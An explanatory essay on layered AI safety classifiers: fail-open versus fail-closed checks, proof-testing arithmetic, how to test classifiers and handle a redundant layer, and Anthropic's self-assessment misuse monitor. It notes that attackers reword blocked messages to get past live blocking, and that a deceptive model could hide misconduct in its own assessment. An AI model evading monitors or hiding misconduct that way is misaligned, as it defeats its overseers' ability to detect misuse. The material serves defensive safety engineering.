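When a check crashes or takes too long, the service has to proceed without its verdict. A check fails open if the service lets the request continue, and fails closed if it withholds the answer. Failing closed makes a fault obvious, because users soon complain. Failing open keeps the service running but removes a layer without anyone noticing, as in the early version of Bhowmik's software that approved memories when it couldn't get a verdict.

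A dominated layer can reasonably fail open while the other layers work, since there is little point in refusing everyone an answer over a check that adds nothing. But if the front layer also fails open and runs on the same servers, one outage can remove both. The company could let the dominated layer fail open only while the front layer is returning verdicts. If both stop, the service could withhold answers on the most dangerous subjects and keep answering other questions.

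A company that buys a filter from a supplier needs to know whether answers still arrive when the filter is unavailable. The surest way to find out is to cut the connection to the filter in a test environment. Microsoft advises customers of its Azure OpenAI service to test its content filter themselves. Microsoft also monitors the service for misuse separately from the filter, which may help it find some harmful requests that the filter missed.

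### Testing a backup on purpose

Engineers run emergency generators and shutdown valves on a schedule to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. This is called proof testing, and a short calculation shows how much it helps:

1. Suppose a backup develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and engineers test it every T years. If λT is small, the chance of a fault between two tests is about λT.
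2. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any time between tests, so on average the backup stays broken for half the interval.
3. The backup is therefore broken for an average share of about λT/2 of the time.

At a rate of 0.1 faults per year, or one every ten years, the results are:

| Time between tests | Average share of time the backup is broken |
|---|---|
| One year | 5% |
| Three months | 1.25% |
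| One month | 0.4% |
| One week | 0.1% |

If the front layer's failures are unrelated to the backup's, these are also the chances that the backup is broken when the front layer fails. If one fault can disable both, the chances are higher.

The calculation also assumes that each test finds every fault and that engineers repair it immediately. Suppose monthly tests can find only 80% of faults, and the other 20% remain until the company rebuilds the check after five years. The detectable faults keep the backup broken about 0.3% of the time, and the others add 0.02 × 5/2, or 5%. Testing weekly would reduce only the 0.3%, so a test that could find more kinds of fault would help much more.

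Faults in software often arrive with an update instead of at a steady rate, so a company should also test its checks after each change to the model, the classifier or the software that connects them. For a safety classifier, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests that the check should block, including ones that earlier layers normally stop, and harmless requests that it should pass.
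2. In a test environment, set the earlier layers to pass everything. For an output classifier, supply stored harmful answers, because the model may refuse to write new ones.
3. Compare the verdicts with the expected ones, and compare the scores with those from the previous test. A check whose scores are drifting toward the threshold may soon start to miss requests.
4. In the live service, send a harmless marker phrase that developers have programmed the check to flag. Do this on every route, including internal tools and contractor platforms.

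Step 4 is necessary because the live service may have different settings from the test environment. Antivirus companies use the same method with a harmless standard file, called EICAR, that their programs flag. The marker shows only that the check runs and can raise an alert, so tests with harmful material are still needed. A monthly marker on Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have exposed the missing classifiers within a month, if someone had put those platforms on the list. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered the platforms a source of risk.

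An alarm for missing verdicts can find the same fault faster. The company compares the number of requests that should have reached a check with the number of verdicts the check returned, and investigates if they differ. The request count has to come from a separate system. In Anthropic's case, the setting that stopped the classifiers also stopped their log, so an alarm that relied on that log would not have gone off. But a comparison with the number of answers served would have shown millions of exchanges and no verdicts.

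Companies can also make it harder to turn a check off by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls under development that would stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than the company intends.

### Five choices for a dominated layer

Once a company knows that a layer is dominated and still works, it can keep the layer as it is, change it, move it or remove it. The right choice depends on evidence that most companies would have to collect on purpose:

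| Choice | Evidence that favors it |
|---|---|
| Keep it as a tested backup | It catches many harmful requests when other layers are off, and it doesn't fail for the same reasons they do |
| Change its threshold | Many harmful requests in the residual score just below the threshold, and few harmless ones do |
| Retrain it on the residual | The company has enough labeled examples of what gets through, and the retrained check catches new examples of the same kind |
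| Move it to offline monitoring | It finds real misuse but also flags too many harmless requests to block them, or attackers could learn from its blocks |
| Remove it | Large tests find no unique catches for any serious threat, and it would add little if another layer failed |

If the company keeps the backup, it has to count the harmless requests that the backup blocks every day, because these blocks affect users even in years when the front layer never fails. It can avoid most of them by running the backup in shadow mode and letting it block only when the front layer stops returning verdicts. It then also has to test the switch that turns blocking on.

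**Changing the threshold.** Lowering a dominated layer's threshold may make it useful, but it uses up some of the false-positive budget. Suppose that lowering C's threshold would stop 20 more harmful prompts and block another 1% of harmless requests. If lowering B's threshold instead would stop 40 more harmful prompts and block the same share of harmless requests, the company should change B. The comparison has to use the residual, because many of the prompts C newly catches, possibly hundreds, could be ones that A and B already block.

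**Retraining the check** can produce the largest improvement because it changes which requests the check recognizes. Karne's retrained guard, for example, caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model would answer, up from 24%. But the residual (the requests that the other layers miss) is small by definition, and a classifier trained on a few dozen examples may learn their wording instead of what makes them harmful. Mixing in requests that the other layers already block helps keep the check useful as a backup. Developers should then test it on new residual requests, requests that the other layers block, and harmless ones.

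A company can move a check that is never used offline, to monitor conversations after users have received their answers. A mistaken flag then takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't deny a user an answer, so the company can tolerate a higher false-positive rate. But monitoring acts too late to withhold an answer, so it suits misuse that builds up over many conversations better than a single answer that could cause a catastrophe.

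Removing the check reduces computation and delay, and lets the company use the freed part of its false-positive budget for a stricter setting on another check. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, removing one check and making the other stricter let through fewer prompts labeled harmful than keeping both. Before removing a check for good, a company can run it in shadow mode for a few weeks and label anything that it alone flags. Removal is hardest to justify when the check covers rare and severe threats, because even a large test can miss the rare cases that only that check would catch.

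A company can combine these choices. For example, it might run a classifier offline on all traffic and use it to block only when the front layer is down.

### A monitor that looks for what other layers missed

Anthropic uses one of its newer layers mainly as an offline monitor. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude assesses each conversation after it has answered:

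1. The system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation.
2. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and whether Claude refused.
3. Claude also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

The assessment takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the results. 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), a Chinese news article on the system, reports that an assessment averages about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation.

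On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversations it missed.

The training may reduce the overlap with refusals that Karne found in other monitors. According to 凤凰网, it included many conversations in which Claude had complied with a harmful request. Anthropic trained Claude on the assessments but not on the harmful answers, so it would learn to recognize such conversations without learning to comply. Because each assessment records whether Claude refused, Anthropic can also measure the monitor separately on refused and answered requests.

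Self-assessment worked much less well for blocking conversations live than for recording flags. In a test with 24 prohibited tasks, blocking flagged conversations immediately reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see from a block which message triggered it, then reword that message and try again. When the system recorded its flags without blocking, it flagged 21 of the 24 test runs.

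The exact effect of blocking is uncertain because the two success rates correspond to only 19 and 13 tasks. The 21 flags also don't mean that monitoring prevented 21 attacks, since the attacker already has the answer by the time someone acts on a flag. Monitoring protects people only if the company can find and close the account before the user does more harm, and if the user can't easily open another.

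Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends those with repeated high-priority flags to its enforcement staff. Grouping helps keep false alarms from overwhelming reviewers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ten million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 mistaken flags. If the mistakes were independent, an organization with 20 harmless conversations in a day would have an 18% chance of at least one mistaken flag, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. The mistakes are probably not independent, because a security company may ask many legitimate questions that resemble attacks. Administrators can authorize particular security research by adding a note to the hidden instruction, as 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) explains.

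The best evidence that the monitor isn't redundant is the large-scale misuse it has revealed since June, which other methods had not identified, according to Zhang and colleagues. More than half of the offending organizations it found had triggered no other alert in the previous month. In one case it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

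This is close to a leave-one-out contribution, counted in organizations instead of requests, though another layer might have caught some of these organizations later. Zhang and colleagues also used the findings to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. The more of the same misuse those classifiers catch, the less self-assessment will add, even if it works as well as before.

The monitor has weaknesses that the other layers may need to cover. It was trained on examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may miss the same problems that model misses. It is also a poor safeguard against a deceptive model, because a model that hid its misconduct in an answer could also hide it in the assessment. A separate monitor would not depend on the honesty of the model it was checking, but it could still make many of the same mistakes.
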